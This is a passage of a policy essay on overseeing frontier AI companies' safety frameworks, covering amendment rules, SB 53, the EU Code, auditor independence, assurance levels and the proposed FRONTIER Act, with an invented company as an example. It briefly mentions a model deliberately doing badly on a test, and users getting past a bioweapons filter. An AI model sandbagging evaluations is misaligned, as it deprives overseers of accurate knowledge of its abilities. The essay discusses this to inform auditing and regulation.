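Under this approach, a company could revise its framework without approval, but the new version would still have to satisfy the principle. Oversight would mean little unless the regulator could demand a correction when a revision fell short. Anthropic accepts part of this reasoning, writing in its 2026 policy that the best arrangement is probably for third parties to decide which companies must argue that their systems are safe and whether those arguments are adequate.

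No prominent scholar seems to advocate requiring a regulator's consent to every amendment to a safety framework. Neither the chapter by Schuett and colleagues nor the 2023 white paper proposes it. The white paper recommends that outsiders assess changes to a model before they take effect, but this does not cover changes to a company's policy. *Towards Enforceable Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* comes closer, since it proposes a statutory oversight body and suggests licences before deployment. A regulator could make a particular framework a condition of the licence and so control amendments indirectly.

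### The wider argument over prior approval

Scholars have argued more about approving models than about approving changes to policies. Daniel Carpenter, a Harvard political scientist known for his work on drug regulation, examines model approval in *Approval Regulation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2024) and, with Carson Ezell, in *An FDA for AI?* (2024). Under approval regulation, a company must run experiments that meet a minimum standard, and the government uses the results to decide whether the company may sell the product. Drug makers have a powerful reason to produce good evidence because they can't sell a drug without it.

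Carpenter and Ezell think simply copying this approval system would work poorly for frontier AI. Regulators would struggle to define the product, and nobody can reliably estimate the probability of some harms. Risks can also spread from one system to another, and many actors build, adapt and deploy a model. But they leave open the possibility that better tests and experience with lighter regulation could make approval workable later.

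A safety framework is a document with a version number, so it is clear what a regulator would be approving. But no experiment shows whether adding the phrase "where practicable" is safe. The regulator would have to rely on arguments and its own knowledge of the company, so approval would lack much of what makes it valuable for drugs.

In *AI Regulation Has Its Own Alignment Problem*, Neel Guha and colleagues question whether governments could run such a system. They examine disclosure, registration, licensing and auditing, and find that all four are hard to carry out, for both technical and institutional reasons. Agencies lack expertise, and there are few agreed standards for deciding whether a system is safe enough to license. A proposal may also fail to address the harm that motivated it, or serve one public goal at the expense of another. These are strong reasons not to create an approval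 office until the staff and standards it needs are available. They count less against requiring companies to tell a regulator what they have changed, although a regulator that can't understand a notice will get little from it.

### What the law requires

*Toward a Federal Framework*, a paper from the Washington think tank CSIS, found that the state and international laws it compared all require companies to maintain and regularly update a safety framework. California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and the EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI all cover what happens when a company changes its framework, but none requires the company to get consent for the change.

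| | Duty when a framework changes | Deadline | Maximum penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | Publish the new version and a justification for any material change | 30 days | $1 million per violation |
| New York's RAISE Act, from January 2027 | Publish the new version and a justification for any material change | 30 days | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations |
| EU Code of Practice | Give the EU's AI Office the unredacted new version, with a record of what changed and why | Five business days after the company confirms the update | 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |

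The two state laws apply to large frontier developers. The EU Code is voluntary, but it helps companies meet their obligations under the AI Act, which provides for the fines. Under the Act, the European Commission can also require a company to reduce a serious risk or withdraw a model. The EU can therefore respond to a bad amendment, but only after the company has made it.

These duties may not cover the most important promises. OpenAI designed a separate document, its *Frontier Governance Framework*, to meet "baseline legal requirements" in California and the EU. OpenAI promises to publish material changes to that document, with reasons, within 30 days. But its promise to halt development of a model with Critical abilities is in the Preparedness Framework, which OpenAI says covers practices that sometimes go beyond the law. Anthropic also keeps a separate compliance framework. A company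 could therefore weaken its more ambitious document and argue that it had not changed the one the law covers.

### Does enforcement reward weak promises?

Under SB 53, California can fine a large developer that fails to follow its own framework. One objection to such fines, as to compliance reviews, is that companies will promise less. Suppose a promise brings a company a benefit *B*, perhaps because customers trust it more, and costs *C* to keep. The company also has a probability *q* of breaking the promise by accident, in which case it pays a fine *F*. It gains from making the promise only if *B* is greater than *C + qF*. With a benefit of $5 million, a cost of $4 million and a 10% chance of an accidental breach, a $1 million fine adds $100,000 to the expected cost, and the promise is still worth making. A $20 million fine adds $2 million, so the company would do better not to make the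 promise.

A small fine has the opposite weakness. If breaking the promise deliberately saves $4 million, a fine of $1 million won't prevent it.

The evidence for the objection is suggestive at best. OpenAI separated its legal document from its more ambitious one, as the objection would predict, but it may also have wanted to keep different legal definitions apart. In December 2025, before California's law took effect, Stelling and colleagues reported that most companies used phrases such as "may consider" or "as appropriate" for major steps like pausing development. Enforcement of that law therefore can't be the main cause of this wording. Anthropic attributes its 2026 retreat to competition.

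The objection that companies will promise less is strongest where the law enforces whatever a company chooses to write. A legal minimum weakens this objection, because a company can't promise less than the minimum. The EU Code partly does this by expecting frameworks to be at least state of the art, although someone must then judge what that means. Lawmakers could also fine companies heavily for concealing a change and lightly for an honest failure to meet an ambitious goal.

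### One amendment under five sets of rules

Larkfield, the invented company from the previous section, plans to release a model on 15 March. In its safety framework, it promises "outside testing of every model". On 1 March, it changes this to "outside testing where practicable", then decides that testing the new model is not practicable in the time left.

| Rule | Who learns of the change, and when | Who outside Larkfield can stop it before the release |
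|---|---|---|
| Free revision | Outsiders learn only if they notice or an employee tells them | Nobody |
| Publication with reasons within 30 days | The public, by 31 March | Nobody |
| Notice to a regulator within five business days | The regulator, by 8 March | The regulator, if it has a separate power to block the release |
| Annual adequacy review | The reviewer, perhaps months later | Nobody |
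| Prior approval | The regulator, when Larkfield applies | The regulator, by withholding consent |

Publication within 30 days would allow Larkfield to release the model 16 days before it had to explain the change. The explanation might still embarrass the company and discourage more such changes. Notice would give the regulator a week, which is enough to ask questions but probably not to test a model. An adequacy review would help in time only if the amendment triggered one immediately and the release had to wait for the result. Under prior approval, the old promise would stay in force until the regulator agreed to the change, so Larkfield would have to arrange the test, postpone the release or knowingly break its own framework.

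Now suppose Larkfield discovers that users of an existing model can get past the filter that blocks help with biological weapons. Its framework names that filter, so replacing it means changing the framework. The engineers have a better filter, but the two can't run together. Each day 200 dangerous requests get through, and the new filter would stop 90% of them. Under the first four rules, Larkfield can switch filters immediately and explain afterwards. If it has to wait 30 days for approval, 5,400 requests get through that the new filter would have stopped.

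Larkfield could have avoided much of this delay by promising a minimum level of protection instead of naming a specific filter. It could then have exceeded that minimum without an amendment, much as OpenAI tightened its security in August 2026 before rewriting its framework.

A regulator could also require approval only for changes that weaken protection. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission does this with nuclear plants' emergency plans. An operator needs approval to make a plan less effective, but it can make other changes itself and report them within 30 days. It must first analyse the effect of each change and keep the analysis on file. Under this rule, Larkfield would need approval to drop its outside tests but could replace the filter at once.

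Larkfield might still describe "where practicable" as a clarification, and the regulator would need to learn of the change soon enough to dispute that description. Some revisions are hard to classify even for people acting in good faith. Anthropic's February 2026 revision, for example, weakened some commitments and added others.

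## How to make review compulsory and keep reviewers independent

An outside reviewer might have disputed Larkfield's claim that "where practicable" was only a clarification. But in a voluntary review, Larkfield chooses the reviewer, pays the fee, decides which documents to hand over and usually has some influence over what is published. It could ask three firms how they would grade its promises and hire the most lenient. That firm would have a reason to stay lenient, because it would know that Larkfield will want another review next year.

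AI evaluators already depend on the companies they assess. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) report in *Frontier AI Auditing* that companies negotiate a separate, confidential contract for almost every outside assessment. Evaluators rarely get more than a few weeks to do the work, and they need the company's goodwill to get access to its next model.

### What happens when the client pays

The best-known warning comes from financial auditing. The accounting firm Arthur Andersen audited Enron, an energy company that collapsed in 2001 after an accounting fraud. Enron paid the firm about $25 million for auditing and $27 million for consulting, so Andersen risked losing both fees if it upset its client. Andersen was also auditing work that its consultants had helped to design. Congress responded by passing the Sarbanes-Oxley Act, which restricted such consulting and created the Public Company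 Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB) to inspect auditors. Auditors still depend on their clients for income, though, and the board's inspectors have repeatedly criticised them for working through checklists mechanically.

Aviation is a closer parallel to a company that reviews itself. Before two Boeing 737 MAX crashes killed 346 people, the US aviation regulator let Boeing certify 96% of the aircraft's parts. The Boeing employees who did this were supposed to represent the regulator, but in internal surveys 39% reported undue pressure from managers.

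Enron and Boeing show that conflicts of interest can be disastrous, but not which remedy works. The best evidence on remedies comes from a two-year experiment on pollution audits in the Indian state of Gujarat. In *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues found that when plants chose and paid their own auditors, the auditors systematically reported emissions just below the legal limit, when the true figures were usually higher. The trial covered 473 plants, according to 3ie, an organisation that funds impact evaluations. For 233 of them, the researchers assigned auditors at random, paid them a fixed fee from a central pool and had independent agencies recheck some of their reports. In the second year, these auditors also earned a bonus for accuracy. They reported more truthfully, and the plants they audited polluted less.

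The experiment changed several things at once, so it can't show whether random assignment alone would have been enough. Pollution is also easier to recheck than AI safety. A second inspector can measure emissions from the same chimney, but two competent reviewers may disagree about whether a safety framework is adequate, and nobody can pay reviewers a bonus for accuracy without knowing the right answer.

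### Four ways to protect a reviewer's independence

As one remedy, Brundage and colleagues propose a non-profit "auditor of auditors", modelled on the PCAOB, that would accredit auditors under standards approved by the government. It could withdraw a bad auditor's accreditation. It could also give a second auditor the same access as the first to check whether both reach the same conclusion, much as the agencies in Gujarat rechecked reports.

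Limits on an auditor's other interests would address the conflict at Enron. Brundage and colleagues want a strict separation between auditing and consulting, waiting periods for people who move between auditors and AI companies, and a ban on lead auditors directly owning shares in the company they audit. They also want auditors to avoid relying on any one client, which is difficult in such a small industry. Other professions often consider a client too important once it provides 10% or 15% of a firm's fees. An auditor that served only frontier companies, for equal fees, would need seven clients to stay below 15% and eleven to stay below 10%.

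A more thorough solution is for someone other than the company to pay the auditor. Regulators could run a common fund, the industry could pay a levy, or insurers could hire the auditors. Insurers want accurate estimates of risk, though an insurer whose policy pays out at most $1 billion has little reason to care how far a disaster's losses exceed that. Brundage and colleagues thought the evidence was still too thin to recommend any of these models, but they wanted progress towards an alternative by the end of 2026. Even if a common fund pays, a company that picks its auditor from a list can choose the most lenient firm.

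The reviewer can report directly to a regulator, which makes it harder for the company to hide or soften a finding. Brundage and colleagues would let companies correct factual errors in a draft, but would record the companies' objections so that readers could see what the auditor changed.

### What a frontier AI audit would cover

Brundage and colleagues define frontier AI auditing as rigorous third-party verification of a company's safety and security claims, and evaluation of its systems and practices against relevant standards. Both require "deep, secure access to non-public information". The standards include the company's own policies, the law, and industry best practice. This goes well beyond a compliance review, because an auditor could also fault a company that kept all its promises but promised too little.

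The audit would cover the whole company. Larkfield's public chatbot might be well protected while its researchers use a stronger internal model without filters. Its engineers might give the chatbot a new tool a week after the audit, or guard the product but leave the model weights exposed. An audit of the chatbot alone could be accurate and still miss these problems. Brundage and colleagues therefore want auditors to examine a company's models, its computing hardware and how it makes decisions. The risks they list include emotional dependence on AI, which companies' own policies cover only in part.

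They propose four assurance levels, which tell readers how much confidence an audit deserves:

| Level | Time and rough cost | Main evidence | What a reader can conclude | What the audit could miss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1: limited | Weeks to a few months; $300,000–$600,000 | Tests of one system, and the company's own statements | The auditor found no glaring problems in that system | Gaps between documents and practice |
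| 2: moderate | Months; $1 million or more | Internal records, interviews across the company, and repeats of some of its tests | The company did what it said in the areas sampled | Problems elsewhere, and careful concealment |
| 3: high | Years; several million dollars a year | Full access to models and records, with continuous monitoring | The company is very unlikely to be hiding a major training run or safety gap | Tampering with the monitoring itself |
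| 4: very high | Continuous; several million dollars a year | Several independent teams, hardware checks and surprise inspections | The findings hold even if the company tried hard to cheat | Entirely new ways of cheating |

A high level means that the auditor is confident, not that the company is safe. In a level 3 audit, the auditor could establish with little doubt that a company's safeguards are poor.

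Brundage and colleagues recommend level 1 as a minimum for all frontier AI and level 2 as a near-term goal for the most advanced companies. They count METR's review of Anthropic's sabotage report among the first level 1 audits. In January 2026, they thought level 3 might become feasible in early 2027 and level 4 in late 2027, if serious investment began soon. At every level, they want a finding to lapse once the facts behind it change, for instance when a company loosens a filter.

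The weak point is the phrase "relevant standards". The authors acknowledge that nobody has yet written generally accepted criteria detailed enough for such audits, and that most existing regulation only requires companies to have some kind of safety policy. Until better standards exist, auditors assessing adequacy must rely heavily on professional judgement. Several of the paper's many authors work for organisations that test or certify AI systems, such as METR, Apollo Research and UL Solutions, which could gain business from the audits it recommends.

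### From voluntary audits to a legal duty

Customers can create demand for audits without a law. Underwriters Laboratories built a large business certifying consumer products partly because buyers and retailers trusted its mark. Brundage and colleagues hope that insurers and business customers will create similar demand for AI audits, and they want governments to require audits when they buy AI for uses such as health and defence. But some developers, such as Safe Superintelligence, don't prioritise selling products, and others may gain from cutting corners. Brundage and colleagues therefore also discuss a legal duty, but they don't propose a particular one.

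Some governance scholars would have private firms carry out most audits while governments set minimum standards and punish negligent auditors. Private firms can pay higher salaries and adapt faster, and under this arrangement no single institution holds all the power over AI oversight. It also raises the problem of who pays the auditors, which a government inspectorate would largely avoid.

In other industries, review has often become compulsory after a disaster. The United States began requiring safety approval for drugs after a sulfanilamide medicine killed more than 100 people in 1937. Aviation was partly an exception. Industry leaders supported federal safety rules in 1926 because they thought flying could not succeed commercially without them.

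### What companies must do now, and what they might have to do

The existing rules and proposals differ greatly in how much they would require:

| | California's SB 53 | EU Code of Practice | FRONTIER Act: compliance audit | FRONTIER Act: adequacy review | White House accord |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Status | Law in force | Voluntary code linked to a law in force | Bill | Bill | Voluntary promise |
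| Who needs a reviewer | Nobody, but large developers must describe how they use outside assessors | Companies that sign, if they can find a qualified evaluator | Developers with revenue above $50 million and at least $1 billion in AI spending over three years | Developers with revenue above $5 billion and at least $10 billion in AI spending over three years | Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX |
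| Standard | None for the assessors | The model's risks | The company's own framework | Whether expected benefits outweigh catastrophic risk | None in the published deadlines |
| Reviewer | The company's choice | An independent evaluator | A competent third party that the company hires | A licensed organisation that the company hires | An auditor that the company hires |
| How often | No set interval | Before release and afterwards | Every year | At least every six months | Hire by 31 December 2026 |
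| Who sees the result | The public learns how far outsiders took part | The EU's AI Office | The public, with redactions, and the regulator | The regulator and the company at the same time, then the public with redactions | Not stated in the published deadlines |
| After a failure | A fine if the company breaks its own framework | Possible action under the AI Act | A fine of up to $1 million a day for breaking the framework | A written response, and an emergency order if catastrophe is imminent | No legal penalty |

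California's approach relies on companies to design their own safety practices and disclose the evidence. Scott Singer, Marta Ziosi and colleagues (2026) write in *Trust but Verify*, a report for the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, that the approach also involves giving government bodies the power to verify what companies claim. They call the state's law, SB 53, "a critical first step", and conclude that California will need to strengthen its system for evaluating frontier AI and make sure that the government receives enough information about serious incidents. They reason that policymakers can't wait for certainty but may entrench bad rules if they act too soon, so a law should first produce evidence. New York and Illinois have adopted frameworks similar to California's.

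The *FRONTIER Act* (2026), a bill before the U.S. House of Representatives, would go much further. Its sponsors include Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, and the House referred it to two committees on 23 July 2026, according to the bill-tracking service LegiScan. OpenAI said in September that it supported parts of the bill, including the independent audits, according to CBS News' *OpenAI backs measure that would require independent audits of AI models*.

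The bill treats compliance and adequacy separately. For the annual compliance audit, neither the company nor the auditor may have a financial interest in the other, and the fee may not depend on the result. The auditor is entitled to access all the records, staff and systems reasonably necessary for the audit, though the company may require auditors to read sensitive material on its premises.

For the adequacy review, a very large developer would have to hire an independent verification organisation licensed by a new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security. The Under Secretary could order extra reviews to check a verifier's findings, and would have to revoke the verifier's licence if models it had verified turned out to have inadequate safeguards. A verifier could keep its licence by showing that it had identified the problem and recommended an adequate remedy that the company failed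 to carry out. This gives verifiers a reason to report problems. But the company still chooses and pays its verifier, and the bill protects licensed verifiers from almost all lawsuits over a catastrophe, even if they were careless, so it relies mainly on the threat of losing a licence to keep reviews rigorous.

The standard of adequacy is also more permissive than it sounds. The bill's test is whether a model's anticipated benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk, given the probability and size of both. If a model had $300 billion in expected benefits and a 10% chance of causing a $1 trillion disaster, the expected loss would be $100 billion. On a simple reading the model would pass, though many voters would probably reject that gamble.

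A bad report would not automatically stop a release either. The company has 14 days to tell the verifier what it will do, and the verifier has another seven to judge whether that is enough. The bill leaves later regulations to specify when a company must take corrective action. If a verifier finds an imminent catastrophic risk, it must tell the Secretary of Commerce within 72 hours, and the Secretary can then suspend the model. The maximum fine for defying such an order is $10 million a day, according to the *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from Rep. Lori Trahan's office. The summary also says the bill would bar states from imposing new duties on third-party auditing of catastrophic risk, so a weak federal system could block a stronger state one.

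The White House accord could produce results sooner, but it requires far less. Six companies signed it in September 2026, and the White House published their deadlines in December. Each company is to hire an external auditor by the end of 2026 and aim to have an independent board committee meet to review compliance by 31 January 2027. Stan (2026) points out in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* that the promises are voluntary and that the auditors have no deadline for finishing their work.

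### Objections to compulsory audits

Perhaps the most serious practical objection is that there are too few auditors. Brundage and colleagues estimate that only a few hundred people work full time on evaluating the safety of frontier AI from outside the companies. A law that created demand faster than the field could grow would encourage hurried, superficial audits. Brundage and colleagues suggest training academics, pairing specialists with large audit firms and accrediting people at several levels. The FRONTIER Act allows for the shortage by starting the adequacy requirement up to a year after the first licensed verifier has capacity. This delay helps with the shortage more than with independence, because people in such a small field move between employers. Since working on *Trust but Verify*, one of its authors has joined Anthropic and one of its advisers has joined OpenAI.

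Even well-staffed reviewers would find it hard to test models reliably. *Proposals for Third-Party AI Assessment in 2026* (2026), by the Center for Democracy and Technology (CDT), a digital rights group, warns that it remains "notoriously difficult" to build evaluations that reliably measure what assessors intend. A model may also deliberately do badly on a test. Brundage and colleagues argue that the goals of an audit should stay fixed while the methods change, and the FRONTIER Act would revoke the licence of a verifier whose methods had become obsolete. Auditors can also check things that don't depend on a model's test scores, such as who approved a release and whether anyone overruled the safety staff.

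Giving reviewers deeper access increases the risk of leaks. Besides familiar controls such as supervised reading rooms, Brundage and colleagues point to newer tools that let an auditor test a model without seeing its weights and without the company seeing the tests. Anthropic and the UK AI Security Institute have tried one of these tools, but only on small systems that were not in commercial use.

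Cost is a weaker objection for the companies these rules would cover. A developer just above the FRONTIER Act's lower spending threshold spends about $333 million a year on AI, so a $1 million audit would add roughly 0.3% to that. But staff time and delays could cost more than the fee.

An audit may also make people too confident. The public often believes that a clean financial audit rules out fraud, but auditors promise only reasonable assurance and have a poor record of detecting deliberate deception. Stating the assurance level and the audit's limits on the front of every report would help if people read it. The White House accord seems particularly prone to this problem because six companies could announce that they have auditors long before anyone sees a finding.

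The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body founded by leading AI companies, maintains that outside assessment complements a company's internal processes and cannot replace them. Brundage and colleagues agree. Security testers hired from outside often find weaknesses that good in-house teams have missed, but the in-house team still has to build and repair the defences. Disagreements between a company and its auditor are harder to handle, because the company could welcome outside assessment as a complement and then ignore the result unless a regulator also sees the report and has the power to act on it.
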